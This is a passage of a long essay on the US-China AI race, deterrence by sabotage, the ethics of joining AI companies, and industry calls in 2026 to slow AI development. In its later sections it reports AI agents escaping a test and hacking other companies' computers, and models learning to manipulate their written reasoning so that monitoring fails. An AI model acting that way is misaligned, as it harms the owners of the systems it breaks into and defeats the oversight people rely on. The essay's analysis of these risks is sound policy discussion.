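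The more powerful AI is, the harder it may be to control, which is a problem for advocates of racing. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) argues that people who expect AI to decide everything have to explain why a lead in models would outweigh energy, factories, minerals and alliances. If they answer that AI will be powerful enough to outweigh them all, they then have to explain why the United States would still be in charge of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that recursive self-improvement is the most plausible way to get a large lead quickly, and also one of the most likely ways to lose control.

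Even if all this goes well and America has an obedient superintelligence six months before China, it would still have to do something with it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires America either to frighten China into accepting American safety rules or to disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. A president who was unwilling to do either would have only a temporary lead. Beating China wouldn't end the contest either, since a survey in 2020 counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

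The best reply is that superintelligence might offer gentler options than the bomb did. In 1946, stopping the Soviet bomb project by force would probably have required a war that killed huge numbers of people. A superintelligence might sabotage a rival's computers without hurting anyone, or make its owner so rich that the rival could no longer compete. That would make the advantage easier to use, but the rival's leaders could foresee it too, and they might act to prevent it.

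ChinaTalk's *AI Race* suggests an "indefinite race" instead, with no clear finish line. Countries benefit from being ahead at each point, but they can recover from falling behind, as Germany did between the world wars. ChinaTalk still thinks the United States needs to have transformative AI first. In such a race, though, a country would want to stay near the front for decades, so it would make little sense to take a large risk of catastrophe for a lead of a few months.

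### Could racing defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the beliefs that make racing attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would let the winner dominate the world, the side about to lose has a very strong reason to attack first, and that reason grows stronger the more the winner stands to gain.

Rendall and colleagues take this danger seriously but give several reasons to doubt that it would lead to war. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, or they may be unable to destroy a rival's program. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see a rival's AI improving itself might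 feel just as threatened. The two countries could also end up fighting over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

They could also stumble into war. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win. A country might not know that an enemy had already hacked its command systems. If it feared that AI could find its nuclear weapons, it might get ready to launch them sooner, or let a machine make the decision. This last possibility is plausible because the Soviet Union built a partly automated "dead hand" system for launching its missiles.

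Racing would also make it harder to keep AI under control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI's capabilities stay below the level that developers know how to handle safely. Researchers can test AI systems to see when they are about to pass that level, but the tests are useful only if developers can stop after a bad result, and stopping would mean losing the race.

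Speed also reduces the time available for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Advocates of racing reply that better models also speed up safety research, since researchers can study them and use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this but point out that better models don't let parliaments pass laws or diplomats negotiate treaties twice as fast. Competing developers would also want their AI assistants to work on the next model rather than on safety.

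The winner might lose what it was racing to protect. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would allow a dictatorship to last forever. Rendall and colleagues, citing *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They add that the United States could lose the race, a more obvious risk that advocates tend to overlook.

These arguments are weakest when a country's rival will race whatever that country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this never happens, and the evidence about China supports them for now, because China doesn't yet seem to be running a crash program. If it began one, they would need to rethink much of their case.

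### Deterrence between AI powers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (who had told Trump that America must win the AI war) proposed a different way to stop a rival from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and calls a race on these terms "global Russian roulette". Under its proposal, any country that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project secretly, with open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centers. This threat would deter every country from trying. The paper calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

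MAIM would have a big advantage over a treaty, because a government would only have to believe that it could wreck its rival's project, rather than trust its rival's promises. MAIM would also remove the reason to race, since everyone else would attack whoever got close to winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, however, that sabotage could slow AI down but not stop it permanently. An attack on a data center doesn't destroy the ideas for better algorithms, and as these improve, developers will eventually be able to do without huge data centers. Cyberattacks might also stop working if AI helps companies find and fix their own security flaws, and then only missiles would be left. A threat to fire missiles at a nuclear power is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous.

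A government could start a war by mistake if it wrongly concluded that a rival's data center was training a superintelligence, perhaps because the rival had become more secretive, and destroyed it. MAIM also works only if both governments already believe that advanced AI is very dangerous or very powerful. If China's leaders think of AI as a tool for factories, they may not realize that Americans would treat a large training run as a reason to attack. Countries living under this kind of threat might also train their AI systems to be aggressive toward each other, and aggression is an undesirable trait in a system they hope to control.

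Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't say which is riskier. A short period of deterrence might be useful if the two governments spent it negotiating something better, but deterrence would be a poor permanent arrangement.

### Checking on a rival, and buying time

Many advocates of racing would accept an agreement to slow down if they could be sure China was keeping it. The AI Futures Project proposed such an agreement in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", with several companies in different countries approaching superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

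Such an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a large data center because it uses so much electricity, but from outside they can't tell whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Both governments would have to give them access to the chips or the buildings. Inspectors would also have to catch small violations if a small lead could be decisive. Countries that cheat would then have to be punished, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there are few concrete proposals for doing so apart from severe economic sanctions.

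This is the strongest objection to relying on cooperation, and it will probably get stronger. An agreement based on inspecting data centers works only while developers need data centers. If better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect, inspectors will have no conspicuous facilities to look for. The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason not to delay an agreement, as well as a reason to doubt that one would hold.

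Some cooperation requires very little trust. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bessent defended a similar idea in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would go on competing but expected to share good practices for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

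People who doubt that China would keep an agreement often favor restricting its supply of chips. In September 2026, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. On this view, keeping China behind would give American companies time to be careful. This is the most appealing version of the case for a lead, because chip restrictions slow the rival instead of speeding up the leader, and they don't require trusting Beijing.

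Liang's remarks suggest that a lack of chips holds Chinese companies back, but only to a degree, since he claimed to be within 18 months of the Americans with a twentieth of their computing power. Export controls give China another reason to build its own chip industry, and they make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. As its headline indicates, Beijing saw Amodei's proposal as a continuation of the Cold War. The American government has also been inconsistent, loosening its controls more than once and allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

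Controls can only provide time, which someone must then use to improve safety. A company that is a year ahead can spend up to about a year on extra testing and research before its rival catches up. If it uses that year to build the next model instead, the controls have preserved its lead without making anything safer. American companies also compete with each other, so a firm that is a year ahead of DeepSeek may be only weeks ahead of another American firm, and would lose its place by waiting. The government could require all of them to wait, but in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

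## Does it excuse the builder that someone else would have done it?

Even if no government makes AI companies wait, nobody has to work for them. People who do work they think is dangerous often say that someone else would do it if they refused. Philosophers argued about this excuse long before AI companies existed, usually with weapons research as the example.

In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find a job. George's health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that he wants George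 to have the job partly because it will otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along with more zeal.

Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, must find it obvious that George should take the job. George's family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. His disgust would count for little, because a utilitarian who had worked out that taking the job was right would consider the disgust irrational.

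Williams thinks this answer is wrong. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he calls "negative responsibility". What George must do with his life can then depend on a zealous stranger's plans. Williams thinks that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that George can't treat a conviction he has built his life around as one satisfaction among many, to give up whenever doing so would increase the total. Williams calls this demand "an attack on his integrity".

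Williams thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. In his other example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot 20 villagers. The captain tells Jim, a visiting botanist, that he will free 19 of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks that Jim probably should. But he adds that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Similarly, a company that races because its rival is racing has still made a choice.

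Someone who could clearly save millions of lives by joining an AI company would be more like Jim than George. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and nobody deciding whether to work on AI knows anything like that.

### When does it make no difference?

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, distinguishes two excuses that people often confuse. One is that my part is too small to matter. The other is that my part makes no difference, because someone else will do it if I don't.

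Glover mostly rejects the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. Sometimes people who make this excuse compare what they can do with the size of the whole problem. Saving one person from a famine matters a great deal to that person, even if the famine continues. At other times, people ignore small harms that add up. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each eating one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes just one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). But the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for the fraction of harm he did to each villager, and that these fractions add up to one whole lunch.

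A student in the class that Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) describes objected that this may not prove much. Everyone in Los Angeles contributes to the smog, but each person's share is so small that it doesn't show that any of them is doing wrong. The objection is reasonable for smog, but a small share of a huge harm can still be large. Suppose that 1,000 people at an AI company together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. An equal share is one in 100,000, and with about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. (The same arithmetic favors a safety researcher who lowers the risk by that much.)

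The bean example doesn't rebut the excuse that someone else will do it. If another bandit were waiting outside the village to replace anyone who stayed home, the villagers would go without lunch whatever one bandit decided. Kagan (2011) describes cases like this as a problem even for people who judge actions only by their results. If enough people do something, the outcome is bad, but no individual seems able to change it.

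Glover argues that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't solve the problem either. Described fully, the choice is to take a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take, and if everyone did that, still nothing would change.

He thinks the excuse often fails for a different reason, which is that taking the job has side effects. A scientist with a conscience could look for useful work instead, which the next applicant might not bother to do. Taking the job makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it a little less so. Someone who has refused can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible without getting fired will have to lie constantly, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. This is a particular problem for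 George, because the world gains from his taking the job only if he does it less well than his rival.

Glover also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects how others choose. A political party that loses votes, for example, looks hopeless and so loses more. If 100 qualified people want ten jobs, 91 of them have to refuse before a single job stays empty. One refusal on its own leaves no job empty, but it might make the next one easier. Williams, however, doubts that George's choice would influence anyone, because other people have probably already made up their minds about such weapons.

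Glover accepts the excuse when the side effects are too weak to matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. Glover rejects the principle, which he takes from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. His reason is that other people may suffer if we refuse to take part in evil. He thinks we can admire someone who follows the principle and still believe they made the wrong decision.

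### How replaceable is anyone?

In career advice, "replaceability" is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you turned down a job. The more replaceable you are, the less difference you make by taking the job. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of a doctor who saves ten lives a week at a charity. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week.

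MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If an engineer turns down a job at a petrochemical company, somebody else will take it and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. So if she takes the job and gives much of her pay to good causes, she may make some people better off and nobody worse off. He compares this to Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill doesn't extend the defense to hit men or concentration camp guards. He is willing to grant that Williams is right about George, but argues that many people choosing a career have no such deep commitment to violate.

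MacAskill helped found the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which made replaceability one of its key ideas. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organization apologized for having sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using this as a partial defense of harmful jobs. Employers often can't find a suitable second choice, and their first choice is usually better than the next.

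Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose you would do 100 units of work in a job. If you refuse, there is a 30% chance that the company finds nobody, and otherwise it hires someone who does 90 units. Without you, the company gets 63 units on average, so by joining you add 37. If the work is harmful, being replaceable reduces the harm you add by almost two-thirds, but the rest could still be large.

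Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that one person's decision sets off a chain of replacements. If you turn down an AI company and it hires a researcher from a competitor, the competitor has a vacancy to fill. The industry as a whole loses a worker if the chain ends with a vacancy that an AI company can't fill. But if the chain ends with a physics teacher moving into AI, the industry loses very little and a school loses its teacher.

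80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. If so, the excuse is weakest for the people the companies most want to hire, because they would be hard to replace. The article adds that if you believe a job is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case for not doing it, even if somebody else will.

### Joining and resigning

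According to the same guide, most jobs at frontier AI companies mainly speed up AI development, including many in sales and marketing, because a more successful company can build better models sooner. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of AI that transforms society, at least until people know how to build it safely. But it describes some jobs in safety research, policy and information security as among the best ways to reduce the danger, even at a company that does harm overall. People in those jobs can use models and computing power that outsiders can't, and they work alongside decision-makers.

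It can be hard to tell which kind of job a person has. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. The method made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. According to 80,000 Hours, even slowing AI down could backfire if chips kept accumulating in the meantime and progress was then faster when it mattered most.

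Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote *Claude's Constitution*, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he thought the company probably did more good than harm, although he was less sure than he would like to be. When he imagined the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he felt worse about "the no-Anthropic case". But he didn't think this settled whether to work there, since people can do good inside a harmful organization. He argued that his background made him especially well suited to the work, so his case depends on the better-hands premise, applied to himself. This is nearly the opposite of claiming that someone else would do the same work if he refused, which he didn't do.

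Jacob Coxon came to a different conclusion. He resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't understood how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

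Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks seem to mostly agree about the danger. They made different choices, but their jobs also differed. If Coxon's research mainly made models more capable and Hubinger's mainly makes them safer, each could have made the right choice about his own job.

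Coxon's resignation also suggests that Williams was too quick to dismiss the influence of one person's example. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. They probably got so much attention because he had worked at both companies, and his former colleagues' agreement made them harder to dismiss. Someone who quietly turns down a job offer sends a much weaker signal. Rotblat also sent a much weaker signal when he left Los Alamos, because security officers had forbidden him to tell his colleagues why.

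Carlsmith worried that people might take his joining Anthropic as a stronger endorsement of the company than he intended, so he published some of his disagreements with it. For example, he is more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks the typical Anthropic employee is. His explanation helps the people who read it, but many more will only hear that he works there.

People can also influence AI companies from inside and after leaving. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* notes that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. But successes like these are easier to find than failed attempts, and 80,000 Hours' guide to working at AI companies warns that internal complaints will often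 change nothing.

### A convenient belief

Any competitor can hold the belief Coxon describes, that no rival would be as responsible as itself. If several do, at most one of them can be right.

A convenient belief can still be true, but we learn little from hearing someone assert it if they would have said so even if it were false. Suppose one of five companies is the most careful, and we have no idea which. If the most careful one would call itself that 95% of the time, and each of the others would do so 90% of the time, hearing a company make the claim raises the chance that it is true from 20% to about 21%.

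We learn more from actions a careless company would be unlikely to take, such as delaying a profitable product, and from people who have no reason to flatter the company. Coxon had just resigned in protest, so his statement that Anthropic's staff understand the risks is better evidence than the company's own word, although people can understand a risk without acting on it. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is credible for a similar reason.

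Self-interest should lower our confidence in a belief most when the people who hold it gain a lot from it, the evidence is unclear, and they won't soon find out if they are wrong. Pilots have an interest in thinking they fly well, but passengers can rely on exams and accident records instead of the pilots' opinion. Nobody can observe what would have happened if an AI company had never existed. The gains are also enormous. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion.

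Carlsmith admitted that owning shares in Anthropic might distort his judgment, and said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the shares lose value. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all, arguing that someone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't "stand to lose huge sums of money" if the evaluation suggests that Claude is unsafe. This seems right, since he would still have a financial stake in the result even if he could comfortably bear the loss.

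80,000 Hours warns that people who join a company because they think it takes the risks too lightly may come to take them lightly too. MacAskill suggests that people guard against a similar danger by declaring their intentions so publicly that they would be embarrassed to abandon them. It may also help to decide in advance what would be a reason to quit. Carlsmith said one reason would be finding that he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted to.

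The public may also hear less from people who change their minds. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it.

People who refuse or resign have their own reasons to believe they chose well. They may enjoy feeling blameless, or need to justify giving up a high salary. But those who stay can comfort themselves in a way that people who leave don't need to. In a post about charitable bankers, the Oxford Uehiro Centre observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do while sharing responsibility for the harm with everyone else involved.

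Even unbiased founders can go wrong as a group. Suppose that a new AI company would do more harm than good, and that ten well-meaning people each have a 20% chance of concluding the opposite. If they make their mistakes independently and any of them can start the company alone, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Whoever goes ahead is likely to have been too optimistic, just as the winner of an auction is likely to have overestimated the prize's value. Founders who learn that others with the same aims and evidence decided against it should therefore doubt their own estimate, even if they have nothing to gain.

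### The people nobody asked

Anyone who builds superintelligence risks everyone's life, and hardly anyone has agreed to that. On worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace imagines having to "risk your family's lives" to win a chess championship. She points out that it then matters a great deal whether you are really in a chess championship. Even if you are, your family might reasonably refuse.

Good intentions can't replace consent. A surgeon who only wants to help, and who is very likely to succeed, still has to ask a conscious patient before operating. If the patient is unconscious and dying, the surgeon may go ahead, assuming the patient would agree. So a good chance of success can sometimes justify acting without consent, but mainly when there is no way to ask.

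In Williams's example, the villagers understand their situation and beg Jim to accept the captain's offer. MacAskill similarly claims that if his engineer does no more harm than her replacement would, the people the company harms would, if well informed, ask her to take the job, because they might gain from her donations and have nothing to lose.

A careful AI company could say the same if it only replaced a more dangerous one. People facing a 20% risk would gladly exchange it for a 10% risk. But if the careful company is an additional competitor and makes the others hurry, the risk may rise, and people would have no reason to agree. The company can't assume their consent until it establishes the net-effect premise.

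The best reply is that abstaining also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. If the careful company shuts down, everybody is left with the careless ones, and people with diseases that AI might cure have to wait. If every choice that endangers others needed the consent of everyone it affects, both building and abstaining would be wrong, so a lack of consent can't always rule a choice out.

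Even if someone else would have built it, building and abstaining are not equivalent. Williams would say that the careless company is responsible for the danger it creates in a way that someone who refuses to compete with it is not. A strict utilitarian would reject this distinction, but should still notice that the builder is judging its own case. If the gamble pays off, the company's founders and investors will receive an unusually large share of the gains, while everyone else bears the same risk of death.

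AI companies also have more options than Jim, who has only a few minutes and can't change the captain's terms. They have had years to tell people how dangerous they think their work is, and to ask for rules that would bind them as well as their rivals. A parliament has a better claim to decide for the public than a company's board does, even though a law isn't the same as everybody's consent and one country's parliament can't speak for the rest of the world.

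People can't agree to a risk they haven't been told about, so it matters that Hubinger and Marks were frank about the risk while still working at Anthropic. Glover ended his paper by advising, half-jokingly, that when "someone else would do it" is a good excuse, it is sometimes better not to say so publicly, because other people would misuse the excuse. That would be bad advice for an AI company, because if it keeps its reasons secret, the people it puts at risk can't point out any mistakes it has made about its rivals or itself.

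## What happened when AI leaders asked to slow down in 2026?

In 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies said publicly that their industry should slow down. AI developers had often explained their speed by saying that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Outsiders could now see what happened when several competitors said they wanted to slow down.

### Earlier calls to stop

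In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, and started his own AI company the same year. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. No leading company announced a pause. In October 2025, the institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence.

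In January 2026, Amodei still considered a slowdown unrealistic. According to Semafor's summary of his essay, he thought democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

His company's position began to change in June. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and the company warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic wanted well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop together, under conditions that others could verify. It argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall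 behind without making the world much safer.

### The employees' letter

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into other companies' computers. A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the think tank IFP later counted more than 1,300.

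The letter warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the effort as preparation in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

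Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. These percentages don't show what the other employees thought, especially since the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

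Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the letter was too mild. The letter opens by saying that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed", although experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or more than 90%. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought the vagueness was worth it because it let people with very different views of the risk sign.

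Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' request would be more useful in a stag hunt. They asked for a way for rivals to check on each other, which is mainly what rivals need in that game, rather than penalties. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no single developer was willing to stop alone and that "we must coordinate to slow down", which is true in both games.

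### "No lab"

On September 6, Pachocki (2026) went further than the letter. He wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

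Part of Pachocki's worry was that OpenAI was losing its best way of checking on its models. These models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI avoids training them on this written reasoning so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But newer models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. Pachocki expected AI progress to depend increasingly on whether developers could trust their monitoring.

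He thought the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI, for example by fixing security flaws before attackers found them. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who understood the stakes. Yet he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on the same day, OpenAI said its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its people worked.

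OpenAI's chief scientist thought the whole field was moving too fast, yet he was helping to speed it up so that OpenAI could keep its place. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because he was saying what everyone should do together while doing what he thought best if they didn't. But it shows that a sincere warning may change little when the person giving it accepts the race-dynamics argument.

### Amodei's three steps

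In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The July hacking had also convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

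He also defended his view that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to make dangerous AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI became critically capable, and they spent it on alignment, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk.

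This is a good reason to think that a month of delay is worth more to alignment researchers now than it was in 2023. But some useful work never needed advanced models. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 writing laws and working out how to verify an international agreement, and in July 2026 the employees' letter was still asking for the tools to do this. Nor does the argument answer what Amodei himself had said in January, that authoritarian countries would keep going. His plan tries to deal with that in its later steps:

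1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
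3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others are complying.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require it of other companies. Outside evaluators could tell rivals whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of racing firms, restraint often depends on firms being able to see fairly quickly whether the others are holding back.

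### Who agreed and who refused

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Musk agreed too. Their three companies build most of America's frontier models.

Trump disagreed. On September 13, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. The next morning he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). He wrote that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers.

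Trump's reply is strongest against a plan in which America slows down and China doesn't. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China and to keep advanced chips away from it, so that the United States would stay ahead while its companies took more care. But Trump could reasonably doubt that China would ever agree, and if it didn't, only the first two steps of Amodei's plan would be left.

Amodei and Trump also agree that who is ahead matters a great deal. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted rather than showed that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

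A post called *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since it considers America the only country able to produce a frontier model. It points out that the need for a global agreement depends on the idea that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If China continues at its current speed, the United States can delay by about the length of its lead before being overtaken, whether it stops completely or only slows down. For example, a country that is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed will take 24 months to make 12 months' worth of progress, delaying its work by a year before it loses its lead.

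Recent estimates of the American lead range from about 7 to 18 months. Without an agreement, the United States could get much of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants if its lead is at the top of that range, but it would use up that lead. It might get somewhat longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too.

Axios adds that about 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a slowdown would be expensive for the United States even without competition from China.

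### Who checks the company?

Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little, or was the wrong person to ask for it. Karpf objected that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them if they get in its way. He was especially doubtful about the outside evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replied that banks let those supervisors in because the government requires it. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

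Pay is part of the problem. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who have the same skills as the company's staff beside them but earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. Money to match those salaries would probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf also quoted another critic's complaint that the nonprofit METR, Anthropic's chosen evaluator, "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

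Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The public needs this kind of information, and its release counts in favor of the arrangement. But Anthropic had already been saying something similar, so a finding that Anthropic wanted to keep quiet would be a better test of METR's independence.

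The government took up the idea of evaluators in a weak form. On September 29, Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

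All the leading American companies had endorsed something like Amodei's first step within three weeks of his essay. They had made no such progress on his second step, an agreement about speed.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

AI companies that agreed to delay their models might be breaking antitrust law, which exists to prevent this sort of agreement between competitors. If all carmakers agreed to delay their next models, for example, they could save money on research while customers kept paying for the old ones. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties. Stanciuc reported that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety.

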